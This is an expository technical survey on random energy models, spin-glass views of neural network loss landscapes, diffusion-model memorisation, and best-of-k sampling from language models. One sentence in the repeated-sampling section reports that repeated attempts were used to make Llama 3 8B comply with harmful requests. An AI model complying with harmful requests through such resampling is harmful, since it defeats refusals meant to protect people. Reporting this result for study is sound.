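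Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when copying begins during training in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of faces. A network with 4 million parameters generated good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. It began to copy the training images only after about 300n steps, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training between these two points gives good new images, and the interval widens as the data set grows.

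With the usual batches of 512 images, each image passes through the network about 150,000 times in 300n steps. Repetition alone does not explain why copying begins later with larger training sets. The delay remained when every step used the whole set, so that at any given step the network had seen each image equally often regardless of the set's size.

Bonnaire and colleagues explain that the exact score has a smooth part, which is close to the true score, and a rough part, which depends on the particular training images. Networks generally learn smooth functions first. They confirm this in a solvable network with a fixed random first layer, where each component of the error decays at a rate given by an eigenvalue of a matrix. With many images and even more random features, the eigenvalues form two well-separated groups. The large eigenvalues correspond to the true score, which the network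 learns in a time that doesn't depend on the number of training images, n, while the small ones correspond to the peculiarities of the training set, which take a time proportional to n.

Wider networks learned to generate good images sooner, but they also began to copy training images sooner. If the data set is large enough for a given network, the network cannot represent the exact score, so it won't memorise the data however long it trains.

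*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also finds that the training time before memorisation begins grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. It reports the same kind of overfitting in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, after fine-tuning on a small data set. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) call the question of why large models don't memorise "largely resolved" by early stopping and this linear growth. They add that large learning rates can also prevent training from reaching the exact score, because the loss minimum there is too sharp. In their view, the open question is what networks learn before they start to memorise.

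Marion and Wu also found that the usual quality scores don't detect copying. They trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured how far the distribution of generated images was from the training images and from unseen test images. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the networks went from generating new images to copying training images, because the training and test sets are so similar. The gap between training and test loss did reveal memorisation, but test loss is a poor measure of how good the images look.

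The collapse time t_C is still useful for a network that stops early, because overfitting is harmful only at noise levels below it. Above t_C, the exact score of the training set is close to the true score, so a network can fit it without copying. Below t_C, the network can produce new images only by departing from the exact score. Biroli and colleagues suggest applying their volume criterion to a trained network by replacing S(t) with the entropy of the network's own distribution, which would account for these departures.

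The images most at risk can also be memorised before the average onset time. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some training images, although a memorisation time proportional to n would be very long for data sets of that size. Repetition is one possible reason, since repeated images have a lower threshold in the exact score and contribute more to the training loss. Developers checking for copying should therefore compare generated images with the most repeated training images as well as with a random sample.

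## Checking the independence assumption

Similar configurations of a real system usually have similar energies, so a modeller who wants to use a random energy model has to measure how fast the correlation between two energies fades as the configurations become less alike. How fast it needs to fade depends on how many configurations there are at each distance from a given one.

### Correlation as a function of overlap

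The binary variables take the values +1 and −1. The overlap q of two configurations is the fraction of variables that agree minus the fraction that differ. If 95 of 100 variables agree, q is 0.9. For two random configurations of 100 variables, q is typically within about 0.1 of zero.

In the family of models from which Derrida obtained the REM as a limit, p variables interact at a time. Every group of p variables has its own random coupling, and it contributes that coupling times the product of its variables to the energy. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is the case p = 2. To find the covariance of two energies, multiply them and average over the couplings. Products of different couplings average to zero, so each group contributes a product of p factors, +1 for a variable that agrees and −1 for one that differs. Summing over all groups gives a covariance of

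(n/2)q^p.

*The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm* (Ros and Fyodorov, 2022) gives this result for energies of variance n, which makes it twice as large. It also covers mixtures with different values of p, whose covariance is a weighted sum of powers of q.

At q = 0.9, the correlation q^p is 0.73 for p = 3, 0.35 for p = 10 and 0.005 for p = 50. For any fixed q below 1, it vanishes as p grows, so the energies become independent. The energies of near neighbours stay correlated up to larger p. With n = 100 and p = 50, two configurations that differ in a single variable have q = 0.98 and a correlation of 0.36.

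One can measure the same curve for any objective by changing k variables in each of a set of random configurations and correlating the energies before and after. This gives the correlation at q = 1 − 2k/n. Changing one variable at a time is enough to estimate p roughly, because the correlation at k = 1 is about 1 − 2p/n. The effective p is therefore n times the mean squared change in energy, divided by four times the variance of the energy. With 1,000 variables, a typical energy change of 11% of the standard deviation corresponds to p = 3.

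This shortcut averages over configurations of one system, whereas the covariance in the model averages over draws of the disorder, with both configurations fixed and their average energies subtracted. The two averages agree in Derrida's family, but they can differ greatly if part of the objective is the same in every draw.

### How much correlation is too much

The expected number of configurations at each energy does not depend on the correlations. For Gaussian energies of variance n/2, the typical minimum therefore cannot be appreciably lower than −n√(ln 2), however strongly the energies are correlated. Correlation can only raise the minimum, because it makes low energies occur in clusters.

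Suppose that n = 100, p = 3, and some configuration has an energy of −81, about the typical minimum of a REM of this size. A configuration that differs from it in five variables then has an average energy of −59 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 4.8. We should expect about 200 of the 75 million such configurations to be below −81 as well. If the energies were independent, we would expect about 10^(−22). So for p = 3, the expected number of configurations near −81 comes from rare draws with hundreds of very low energies, and a typical draw has none.

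The same comparison works at any overlap. Let exp(nS(q)) be the number of configurations at overlap q with a given one, and let c be the correlation of their energies. If one configuration is at the REM's lowest energy, the expected number of others at overlap q that are equally low is roughly

exp(n[S(q) − (ln 2)(1 − c)/(1 + c)]).

The REM's minimum is reliable if the bracket is negative at every overlap between 0 and 1 − 2/n. At q = 0.9, S is 0.199. For p = 3, the subtracted term is 0.109, so the bracket is positive and the test fails. For p = 10, the subtracted term is 0.335, so the bracket is negative at that overlap, and with n = 100 it is negative at all the others too.

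### Correlated energies on a tree

Derrida proposed the generalised random energy model in 1985 to include correlations while keeping the model solvable. The configurations are the leaves of a tree, every branch has an independent Gaussian energy, and the energy of a configuration is the sum of the branch energies along its path from the root. Dorlas and Dukes (2001), in *On The Generalised Random Energy Model*, explain that the tree imitates the structure of Parisi's solution of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

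In a two-level model with half the entropy at each level, 2^(n/2) branches each carry 2^(n/2) configurations. If the branches contribute 70% of the energy variance and the individual configurations 30%, the energies of two configurations on the same branch have a correlation of 0.7, and those of configurations on different branches are independent.

The branches form a REM with entropy (n/2) ln 2 and variance 0.7n/2. It freezes at β = 2√(0.347/0.7) ≈ 1.41, and its lowest energy is −0.493n. The tips on any one branch form a second REM, which freezes at β = 2√(0.347/0.3) ≈ 2.15 and lowers the energy by at most 0.322n. The ground-state energy is therefore −0.815n, compared with −0.833n for independent energies. Counting states without accounting for the branches gives too low a ground-state energy, because a state at −0.833n would most likely get −0.583n from its branch and −0.250n from its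 tip, and no branch has an energy as low as −0.583n.

Between β = 1.41 and 2.15, the system has settled on a few branches but still moves among many tips. At β = 1.67, where the plain REM has no entropy to leading order, this system has an entropy of 0.139n, equivalent to about a million configurations for 100 variables. Yet ln Z per variable is nearly the same in both, at 1.375 for this system and 1.386 for the plain REM.

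Reversing the shares restores the plain REM result. If the branches have 30% of the variance, the branch contributes only −0.250n to the lowest energies, and many branches have energies at least that low. The system freezes once, at β = 1.67, and the ground-state energy is −0.833n, although the energies of configurations on the same branch still have a correlation of 0.3. Dorlas and Dukes found that an earlier rigorous solution had missed this distinction.

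For any number of levels, the free energy equals that of the plain REM if the cumulative share of the variance, counted from the root, never exceeds the cumulative share of the entropy. This condition is weaker than the test based on pairs. With two levels of equal entropy, the pair test fails once the branches have more than a third of the variance, but the REM's free energy remains correct until they have more than half.

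In the continuous random energy model, the number of levels goes to infinity. Bovier and Kurkova (2005), in *Energy Statistics in Disordered Systems*, describe a tree by a step function A(x), the correlation of two configurations whose paths coincide for a fraction x of the way, and with infinitely many levels A can be a smooth curve. If x measures the share of the entropy and the slope A′ decreases with x, the level at x freezes at

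β(x) = 2√(ln 2/A′(x)).

For A(x) = 2x − x², freezing starts at the root at β ≈ 1.18 and is not complete at any finite β. At β = 2, the first 65% of the path is frozen. The ground-state energy is −0.785n. If A is not concave, the smallest concave curve above A replaces it in the formula. If A never rises above the diagonal, that curve is the diagonal, and the result is the plain REM. These formulas give the energies of the best configurations but not how much computation it takes to find them.

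### Why nearby levels look independent

The gaps between energy levels can look random even when the energies are strongly correlated. In number partitioning, the task is to divide n numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. The energy is the difference between the sums, divided by √n. The 2^(n−1) energies are correlated because they all depend on the same n random numbers. With 20 numbers of typical size 1, moving one number to the other group changes the energy by about 0.45, but neighbouring levels near zero are about 0.0000024 apart. Two partitions with almost the same energy are therefore very unlikely to be similar.

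Bauke and Mertens conjectured in 2004 that in most disordered systems with discrete variables, the energy levels closest to a fixed energy form a Poisson process after rescaling, as in a REM. Here the fixed energy is measured in standard deviations from the mean. The configurations at these levels should also have overlaps close to zero. Bovier and Kurkova proved the conjecture for Derrida's p-variable models and for many spin glasses with short-range interactions. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved it for number partitioning in *Proof of the local REM conjecture for number partitioning I*.

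The conjecture is about ordinary energies, but the best configurations have energies about √n standard deviations from the mean. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *Proof of the local REM conjecture for number partitioning II* that, for number partitioning, the conjecture holds at energies much smaller than n^(1/4) standard deviations and fails at any fixed multiple of n^(1/4). They also showed that, for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, it holds at energies much smaller than n and fails at any small fixed fraction of n.

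A simple estimate reproduces both limits. Two random configurations have an overlap of about 1/√n, so their energies have a correlation of about 1/√n in number partitioning and 1/n in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. If two energies have correlation c, the probability that both lie x standard deviations from the mean is about exp(cx²) times what it would be if they were independent. This factor stays close to 1 only if x is much smaller than n^(1/4) in number partitioning and √n in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. At an energy of −0.3n in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the expected number of pairs of levels in a narrow window is about 25% higher than for independent levels. With p = 3 or more, typical pairs are too weakly correlated to matter even at energies proportional to n, so only unusually similar configurations can make the independence assumption fail.

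In the generalised REM, Bovier and Kurkova found that the conjecture holds until the first level of the tree freezes. In the two-level example, this happens at ±0.704n, whereas the minimum is −0.815n. At lower energies, the energy levels in a small window come from a few branches, so their density varies randomly from draw to draw. They suggested that the critical temperature might set the limit in other systems too, but Borgs and colleagues disproved this for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

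Random sampling also hides correlations. *A new REM conjecture* showed that the energies of a sparse random subset of configurations behave like those of a REM over their whole range, not just in a small window. The proof covered only subsets with fewer than exponentially many configurations. Concetti and Franchini extended the result to exponentially large subsets for an energy that is a sum of random terms, one for each variable. With 100 variables that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, the subset can contain about one configuration in a thousand. Even so, setting each variable separately minimises this energy exactly.

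Suppose a modeller scores a million random configurations of 1,000 variables and finds that the lowest energy levels are spaced like those of a REM. The largest overlap between any two of these configurations is about 0.23, so the sample contains no similar pairs, and its energies would look independent for almost any objective. A useful test has to include configurations found by an optimiser and the neighbours of those configurations.

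### A deep network as a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, used a p-variable model to explain why large networks train reliably. Their network has H layers of weights and one output, and its hidden units output zero when their input is negative. The output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each active path contributes its input value times the product of the H weights along it, so H takes the place of p. To turn this sum into a spin glass, they assumed that:

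- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network all paths from one pixel start with the same value.
- Every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the inputs.
- A much smaller set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the network, would give nearly the same outputs.
- The mean square of these weights is fixed, so they lie on a sphere.

For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the first assumption replaces 784 input values with 78,400 independent ones. The reduced model has Λ = √78,400 = 280 distinct weights instead of 78,500.

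The loss then equals a constant plus the energy of a spherical spin glass, which mathematicians had already analysed. Its low minima all lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. With H = 3, the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ for energies of variance Λ, so the highest minima in the band are within 1.5% of the global minimum. Critical points above the band are almost all saddle points with many downhill directions. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent gets past the saddle points and reaches the band, that minima there perform well on test data, and that looking for the global minimum is pointless.

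Choromanska et al. tested these ideas by training 1,000 networks of each of several sizes on MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. As the number of hidden units grew from 25 to 500, the final test losses became more alike, and the correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41. The weaker correlation supports the view that the very lowest training loss is not worth pursuing.

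However, these networks had one hidden layer, so H = 2. The energy of the corresponding spherical model is a quadratic function with only two minima, which are mirror images of each other. The theory's band of many minima therefore doesn't exist for the networks in the experiment, and the narrowing of the losses must have another explanation.

The model also omits what the network is supposed to learn. In the derivation, the labels either drop out or affect only the constant. In a real classifier, most of the variation in loss between settings of the weights is the same for every training set. If losses on single examples vary by about 1, the average over 10,000 examples varies by about 0.01 from one training set to another, whereas training a ten-class classifier reduces the average loss from about 2.3 to near zero. One of the models that Ros and Fyodorov describe, which add a term that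 depends on the overlap with a special configuration, would be more suitable.

Overlap is also a poor measure of similarity between networks. Rearranging the 100 hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, and there are about 10^158 ways to do it. A rearrangement that moves nearly all the units has almost no overlap with the original but has the same loss.

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" in *Open Problem* (2015) and asked whether others could remove some of them. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation to other kinds of hidden unit and reported strengths and weaknesses of the spin-glass models. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), nobody has verified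 the independence and redundancy assumptions for practical architectures.

### Training compared with glassy dynamics

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) compared the training of real networks with the cooling of a p = 3 spherical spin glass. They measured how far the weights moved between a waiting time and a later time. In a glass, this movement slows as the system gets older, which physicists call ageing.

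Both systems aged at first, which Baity-Jesi and colleagues attributed to a growing number of flat directions rather than to high barriers. The spin glass then remained above its lowest energies and kept ageing, whereas the networks reached nearly zero loss and stopped ageing. After that, the networks' weights drifted at a rate set by the noise in the gradients. These results held for four architectures, from a network with one hidden layer to an 18-layer ResNet.

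When they reduced the one-hidden-layer network from 10,000 hidden units to 10, its loss no longer reached zero and its movement during training resembled that of a glass. They conjectured that there are two phases, an easy one for networks with more than enough parameters and a glassy one for networks with too few.

Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, found that very small networks have many separate minima. In a problem with three inputs and four outputs, they found 162 minima with three hidden units and 19,045 with six. The low minima classified new examples much as the global minimum did, which agrees with part of what Choromanska and colleagues claimed.

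In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a controlled amount of noise. Unlike in a structural glass, relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and the weights did not become trapped in cages. The networks still aged at low temperature, so the analogy with glass partly holds.

### Paths of low loss

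In a REM with 100 variables, the minimum energy is typically about −81, and the lowest energy among the minimum's 100 neighbours is about −18. Every path out of the minimum therefore starts with a climb of at least about 63.

The loss landscapes of neural networks look very different from the random energy model. In 2018, two groups found curved paths of nearly constant loss between solutions from separate training runs. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that, for sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear units and any given loss value, all weight settings with a loss below that value form one connected region. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that "local optima" is the wrong name for solutions connected in this way.

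Straight paths between solutions usually cross a barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines the barrier as the most by which the loss on the straight line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), the barrier between two solutions was high, but a simple curve between them avoided any increase in loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight paths often work once the two networks' symmetries are matched. Some of the apparent ruggedness therefore comes from comparing equivalent networks in different arrangements.

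Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, matched a wider set of symmetries and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers. At larger scale, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports low barriers for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but a much higher one for OLMo-7B. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier can be arbitrarily high in some linear networks, even after rearranging the units of the first two layers.

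Training will not necessarily follow a path of low loss. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found such paths between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The loss was often lower along the path than at its ends, but the curvature was much higher, so the region of low loss was narrower. When they placed a network on the path and restricted its movement to the path, noisy training pushed the network back to the nearest end, even where this increased the loss. The push was stronger with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

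This is the usual competition between energy and entropy, but it depends on position. At a given temperature, the width of a valley in one direction is proportional to one over the square root of its curvature. (The toy calculation by Di Carlo and colleagues omits the square root.) If the curvature doubles in 100 directions, the available volume shrinks by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. The overall density of states adds up the volumes at each loss, wherever they are, so we cannot tell from it that the wide regions are at the ends of the path and the narrow ones are in between.

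### When the density of states is enough

A modeller can rely on the density of states alone if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the question only about how many good configurations there are, how good they are, or the free energy? Their positions, the paths between them and the time needed to reach them all require more information.
2. Has the modeller removed exact symmetries, and separated the part of the objective that is the same in every draw? That part belongs in a signal term.
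3. Does the measured correlation satisfy the pair test at every overlap? If the configurations form a natural tree, it is enough that the share of the variance never exceeds the share of the entropy, counting from the root.
4. Do the best configurations that separate optimiser runs find have overlaps as small as those of random pairs? Large overlaps are a sign of clusters.
5. Is the required accuracy realistic? In the two-level example, ignoring the correlations changes the ground-state energy by only 2%, but freezing starts at a β 15% lower than the REM predicts and finishes at one 29% higher.

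If the third or fourth answer is no, the count still gives a lower bound on the minimum. For a network's training loss, the second and third answers are the hardest to establish.

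## Judging how hard the landscape is to search

The lowest energy, the shape of the Boltzmann distribution, and the energy an algorithm can reach in feasible time are separate questions. For the basic model with n = 100, the lowest energy is about −81. At β = 2, the Boltzmann distribution puts most of its probability within a few units of that energy, but a search that evaluates a trillion configurations reaches only about −50. Correlations between energies sometimes close this gap.

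### The best of k evaluations

If the energies are independent, evaluating one configuration gives no information about any other, so no search method beats picking untried configurations at random. The lowest energy found in k evaluations is the minimum of k Gaussian draws with variance n/2, which is near −√(n ln k). This is a fraction √(log₂ k / n) of the ground-state energy, −n√(ln 2).

For n = 100, a million evaluations reach 45% of the ground-state energy and 10^12 reach 63% (42% and 62% with finite-size corrections). Reaching 90% would take about 2^81 ≈ 2 × 10^24 evaluations. Progress is slow because the k-th evaluation sets a new record with probability 1/k, so a million evaluations produce about 14 records.

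The Boltzmann distribution is just as hard to sample. At β = 1, well above the freezing temperature, the typical energy is −50, and finding one configuration that low takes about a trillion evaluations. In the REM, the number of evaluations needed to sample grows exponentially with n at every fixed β above zero. Sampling is therefore already hard at temperatures above the freezing transition at β = 1.67, where the entropy per variable reaches zero.

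Random guessing does about as badly in many correlated landscapes, but it is no longer the best strategy. If the energy is a sum of independent random terms, one per variable, flipping each variable once and keeping the improvements finds the minimum. For n = 100 and the same total variance as before, this takes 101 evaluations and reaches about −56, lower than a trillion random guesses would reach.

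*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this difference for sequences whose reward is the average of their symbols' rewards. If a sequence has 100 symbols that each score 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best of ten random sequences scores about 0.58 on average, and the best of a million about 0.74. Drawing each symbol ten times and keeping the best draw gives an average score of 0.999, using the same number of symbols as ten full sequences. The paper shows that the ideal Boltzmann distribution is the same whether defined for symbols or for whole sequences, so the gap comes entirely from the search procedure. It also states that the reward of real text is almost certainly not additive.

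### Repeated sampling from a language model

A common way to improve a language model's answers is to sample k of them and keep the one that a checker or reward model scores highest. Recent analyses of this method use extreme value theory without naming the REM, but the calculation is much the same. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives the Gaussian formula for the best reward, including the finite-size correction, and finds that the Gumbel law closely fits simulated normal draws for k of 32 or more.

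Separate answers to the same prompt are independent draws, so the assumption of independence holds here. The problems are that prompts differ in difficulty and that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

With a perfect checker, k attempts at a problem all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of one attempt. This falls exponentially with k. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the average over 128 mathematics problems followed a power law for Pythia language models. The explanation is that p varies between problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. If the density of problems near p = 0 is cp^(α−1), averaging (1 − p)^k over problems gives

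cΓ(α)k^(−α).

For example, if the density of success rates p across problems is 1/(2√p), the average success rate is one third, and 100 attempts still leave 8.9% of problems unsolved. If every problem had a success rate of one third, the failure rate would be about 10^(−18). Rare cases control the result, as they do for the average of Z, and here they are the hardest problems. The power law is therefore a property of the set of problems, and it disappears if the set has no tail of very hard problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports one exception to the power law, for repeated attempts to make Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests.

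*GSM-Infinite* (2025) measured the area under the curve of accuracy against problem length for two small models. The area grew linearly with ln k, where k is the number of samples, so each doubling of k added about the same area. The gains were largest on the shorter problems.

When the checker is imperfect, more samples can make the answer worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are Gaussian, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with k and eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up at about

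k* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, k* is 7 for σ_w = 1.5, about 260 for σ_w = 1.3 and about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2.

Yano and colleagues propose stopping sampling at k*. They estimate k* without labels by fitting two Gaussians to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. A small error in the fitted spreads changes k* greatly, and the assumption fails on problems where the reward model prefers wrong answers.

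If the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong answers, by a ratio r = σ_c/σ_w, the failure rate falls as a power of k. Yano and colleagues give the exponent as 2(r − 1), but they apply the Gumbel law far out in its tail. Counting the wrong answers that beat the best correct one gives r² − 1 instead. The best correct answer scores about rσ_w√(2 ln k), and each of the roughly k wrong answers exceeds that with probability of about k^(−r²), so the expected number that do is about k^(1−r²). When r = 1.5, the exponent is 1.25 instead of 1.

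Software tests are a simpler kind of imperfect checker, since an answer either passes or fails. If an attempt is correct with probability p and is wrong but passes with probability f, an answer that passes is correct with probability p/(p + f), however many attempts it took to find. Stroebl et al. (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models had higher false positive rates on two programming benchmarks, so no number of attempts would let them match a sufficiently strong model's single-attempt accuracy. With a penalty for false positives, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

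Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve a regression version in which a judge chooses among k random predictions. If the judge scores predictions against the true function, the squared error falls as 1/k², because the closest of k predictions lies at a distance of order 1/k from the target. This is the case of an energy with a lower bound. If the judge uses the wrong function, the chosen prediction instead approaches the value that the judge scores highest, and the error can rise beyond some finite k. They observed a similar optimal k when small language models answered school mathematics questions and a second model scored the answers.

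Random guessing can even work on a pretrained model's weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The fraction of perturbations that improved accuracy by a given margin grew with model size. In one experiment, they made 5,000 perturbed versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Letting the best versions vote on each answer was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Part of the improvement came from better formatting, and voting requires running several models for every answer.

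If a fraction δ of perturbations is good enough, random guessing takes about 1/δ attempts to find one. Computing δ from the density of states over all possible weights would give a value far too small for guessing to work, but the search only needs good weights to be common near its starting point. In a small model of one-dimensional signals, Gan and Isola found useful perturbations around weights pretrained on several types of signal, but not around random initial weights. Pretraining had moved the search to a region where guessing works. A random energy model has no such regions because its energies are independent.

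### Local moves and traps

An algorithm that changes one variable at a time stops at a local minimum, a configuration with lower energy than all its neighbours. In a REM, a configuration and its n neighbours are equally likely to be the lowest of the group, so on average one configuration in n + 1 is a local minimum. Majumdar and Martin show in *The Statistics of the Number of Minima in a Random Energy Landscape* that the distribution of the number of minima doesn't depend on the distribution of the energies, as long as they are independent and continuous.

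With 100 variables there are about 10^28 local minima. A typical one has the lowest of 101 random energies, its own and those of its 100 neighbours, so its energy is about −18, less than a quarter of the way down to the ground state. A descent that accepts any improvement gets stuck after about five moves. After each move, a random fraction of the previously better configurations are still better, so the natural logarithm of their number falls by 1 on average. The descent ends when so few remain that none of the 100 neighbours is likely to be among them.

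Thermal noise lets the system climb out of a minimum, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the energy it must gain. At β = 2, leaving a minimum at −25 through a neighbour at −18 takes about e^14 ≈ 1.2 million attempts at that move. Leaving the ground state takes more than 10^54 attempts.

In 1992 Bouchaud proposed a model of glasses in which the system jumps at random between such traps and stays in each for a time proportional to exp(−βE). If the density of traps grows as exp(bx) with the height x, the chance that a stay lasts longer than t falls as t^(−b/β). When b is less than β, the mean stay is infinite in the limit, and the longest stay so far takes up a sizeable share of the elapsed time. This produces ageing, because a system that has run for longer has found deeper traps and takes longer to leave them. For b/β = 1/2, the system has a 50% chance of still being in the same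 trap when its age has doubled, whatever its age was.

The slope b is β_c at the bottom of the spectrum, but a system that has sampled k configurations has only reached an energy of −√(n ln k), where the slope is 2√((ln k)/n). For n = 100 and a million configurations, the slope is 0.74. This is less than 1, so a system at β = 1 can age even though its equilibrium distribution is not frozen. It stops ageing when it reaches its equilibrium energy of −50, where the slope equals β. Ageing in a training run is therefore evidence of slow exploration, but it does not show that the system is beyond its freezing transition.

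Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a different kind of trap in a language model's written reasoning. Easy steps, such as algebraic manipulations, link states into dense clusters, and only rare, hard steps lead from one cluster to another. The reasoning can stay in a cluster for a long time because few steps lead out, not because its states have especially low energy.

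In smoother landscapes, one has to count the minima and saddle points at each energy. Ros and Fyodorov call the logarithm of this number, divided by the number of variables, the complexity. It indicates how far a descent can go before minima start to trap it. For all the minima of a REM together, the complexity is ln 2, the highest possible value for binary variables. Adding a strong enough signal term can reduce the complexity to zero, and Ros and Fyodorov expect optimisation to become easy at that point. Escape times are harder to calculate, because one has to find the saddle points that connect to a given minimum.

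### Searching a tree one level at a time

If a search algorithm can evaluate the energy of a branch in the two-level tree before looking at its leaves (the configurations on it), it can pick the best of the 2^(n/2) branches and then the best of the 2^(n/2) leaves on that branch. This takes about 2 × 2^(n/2) evaluations. For n = 100, that is about 2 × 10^15 instead of 10^30.

If the branches have 70% of the variance, this search reaches the ground-state energy of −0.815n. If they have 30%, it reaches the same energy, but the ground state is lower, at −0.833n. That state is on a branch near −0.250n, not on the best branch, which is at −0.322n. With 100 variables, there are about a million branches near −0.250n, and only about one of them has a leaf low enough to reach −0.833n. Finding the ground state therefore requires searching about a million branches, which takes 2^70 ≈ 10^21 evaluations.

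With more levels, the search needs far fewer evaluations. Suppose the 100 variables form ten levels with equal variance, and each node has 1,024 branches. Picking the best branch at every level takes 10,240 evaluations and reaches an energy of about −73 on average, whereas the same number of random guesses reaches −27.

For the continuous random energy model, in which A(x) is the cumulative share of the variance, Addario-Berry and Maillard (2018), in *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models*, determined exactly what a search can reach. Converted to variance n/2, their threshold is

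E* = −n√(ln 2) ∫₀¹ √A′(x) dx.

An algorithm can reach any fixed energy per variable above E*, even one only slightly above it, in time proportional to n. Below E*, every algorithm needs exponentially many evaluations, even if it can read the energy of any node in the tree. The ground-state formula replaces A with the smallest concave curve above it, so the ground-state energy per variable equals E* only if A is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from the root to the leaves.

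Ho (2023), in *Sampling from the Gibbs measure of the continuous random energy model*, found the corresponding threshold for sampling from the Boltzmann distribution. If A is concave, an algorithm can sample efficiently at every β. Otherwise, sampling becomes exponentially hard beyond

β_G = 2√(ln 2/a),

where a is the largest slope of A among the levels at which A lies below the concave curve.

These results apply to the two-level example if each level's variance is spread evenly over its n/2 variables. This keeps the ground-state energies the same and reduces the computation needed to reach an energy of −0.815n from exponential in n to roughly proportional to n.

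| Share of variance, first half and second half | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-state energy | −0.815n | −0.833n |
| Lowest energy within reach of an efficient search | −0.815n | −0.815n |
| β at which freezing starts | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| β at which sampling becomes hard | never | 1.41 |

The freezing temperature is not a reliable guide to how hard the system is to sample. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the system freezes but remains easy to sample. With shares of 0.3 and 0.7, its free energy is exactly that of a plain REM, and sampling becomes hard before the system freezes.

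Ho's algorithm samples a short block of levels from that block's Boltzmann distribution, moves to the chosen node, and repeats. Its error per variable approaches zero as n grows, but the total error may still grow. If the total KL divergence is 10 nats, for example, the algorithm's probabilities can differ from the true ones by a factor of about e^10 ≈ 22,000. *Sampling from the Continuous Random Energy Model in Total Variation Distance* (Lee and Wu, 2024) meets a stricter standard, a small total variation distance from the true distribution, also in polynomial time, at high enough temperatures.

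Difficulty also depends on which moves the search can make. Ho cites a result by Nascimento and Fontes that a standard local dynamics on trees with finitely many levels relaxes exponentially slowly at every temperature. This result alone doesn't show that a run from a random start would be slow, because the relaxation time includes escape from the deepest traps, which a hot system rarely visits. The dynamics moves only between leaves, while Ho's algorithm uses the energies of partial configurations. In a search over text, scoring partial answers would help in a similar way only if a good partial score makes a good final score more likely.

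### A perceptron with binary weights

The binary perceptron shows how misleading an equilibrium calculation can be about learning. It has n weights, each +1 or −1, and must classify αn random patterns with random labels. The predicted label is the sign of the dot product of the weights and the pattern. The energy is the number of misclassified patterns, and a solution is a setting of the weights that classifies every pattern correctly.

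In 1989 Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to calculate that solutions typically disappear at α ≈ 0.833, where their entropy reaches zero. Mathematicians have since proved matching lower and upper bounds on this threshold, subject to numerical conditions. The expected number of solutions stays above one until α = 1, because each pattern rules out half of the weight settings on average, leaving 2^(n(1−α)). With 1,000 weights and α = 0.9, the expected number is 2^100, but a typical set of patterns has no solution.

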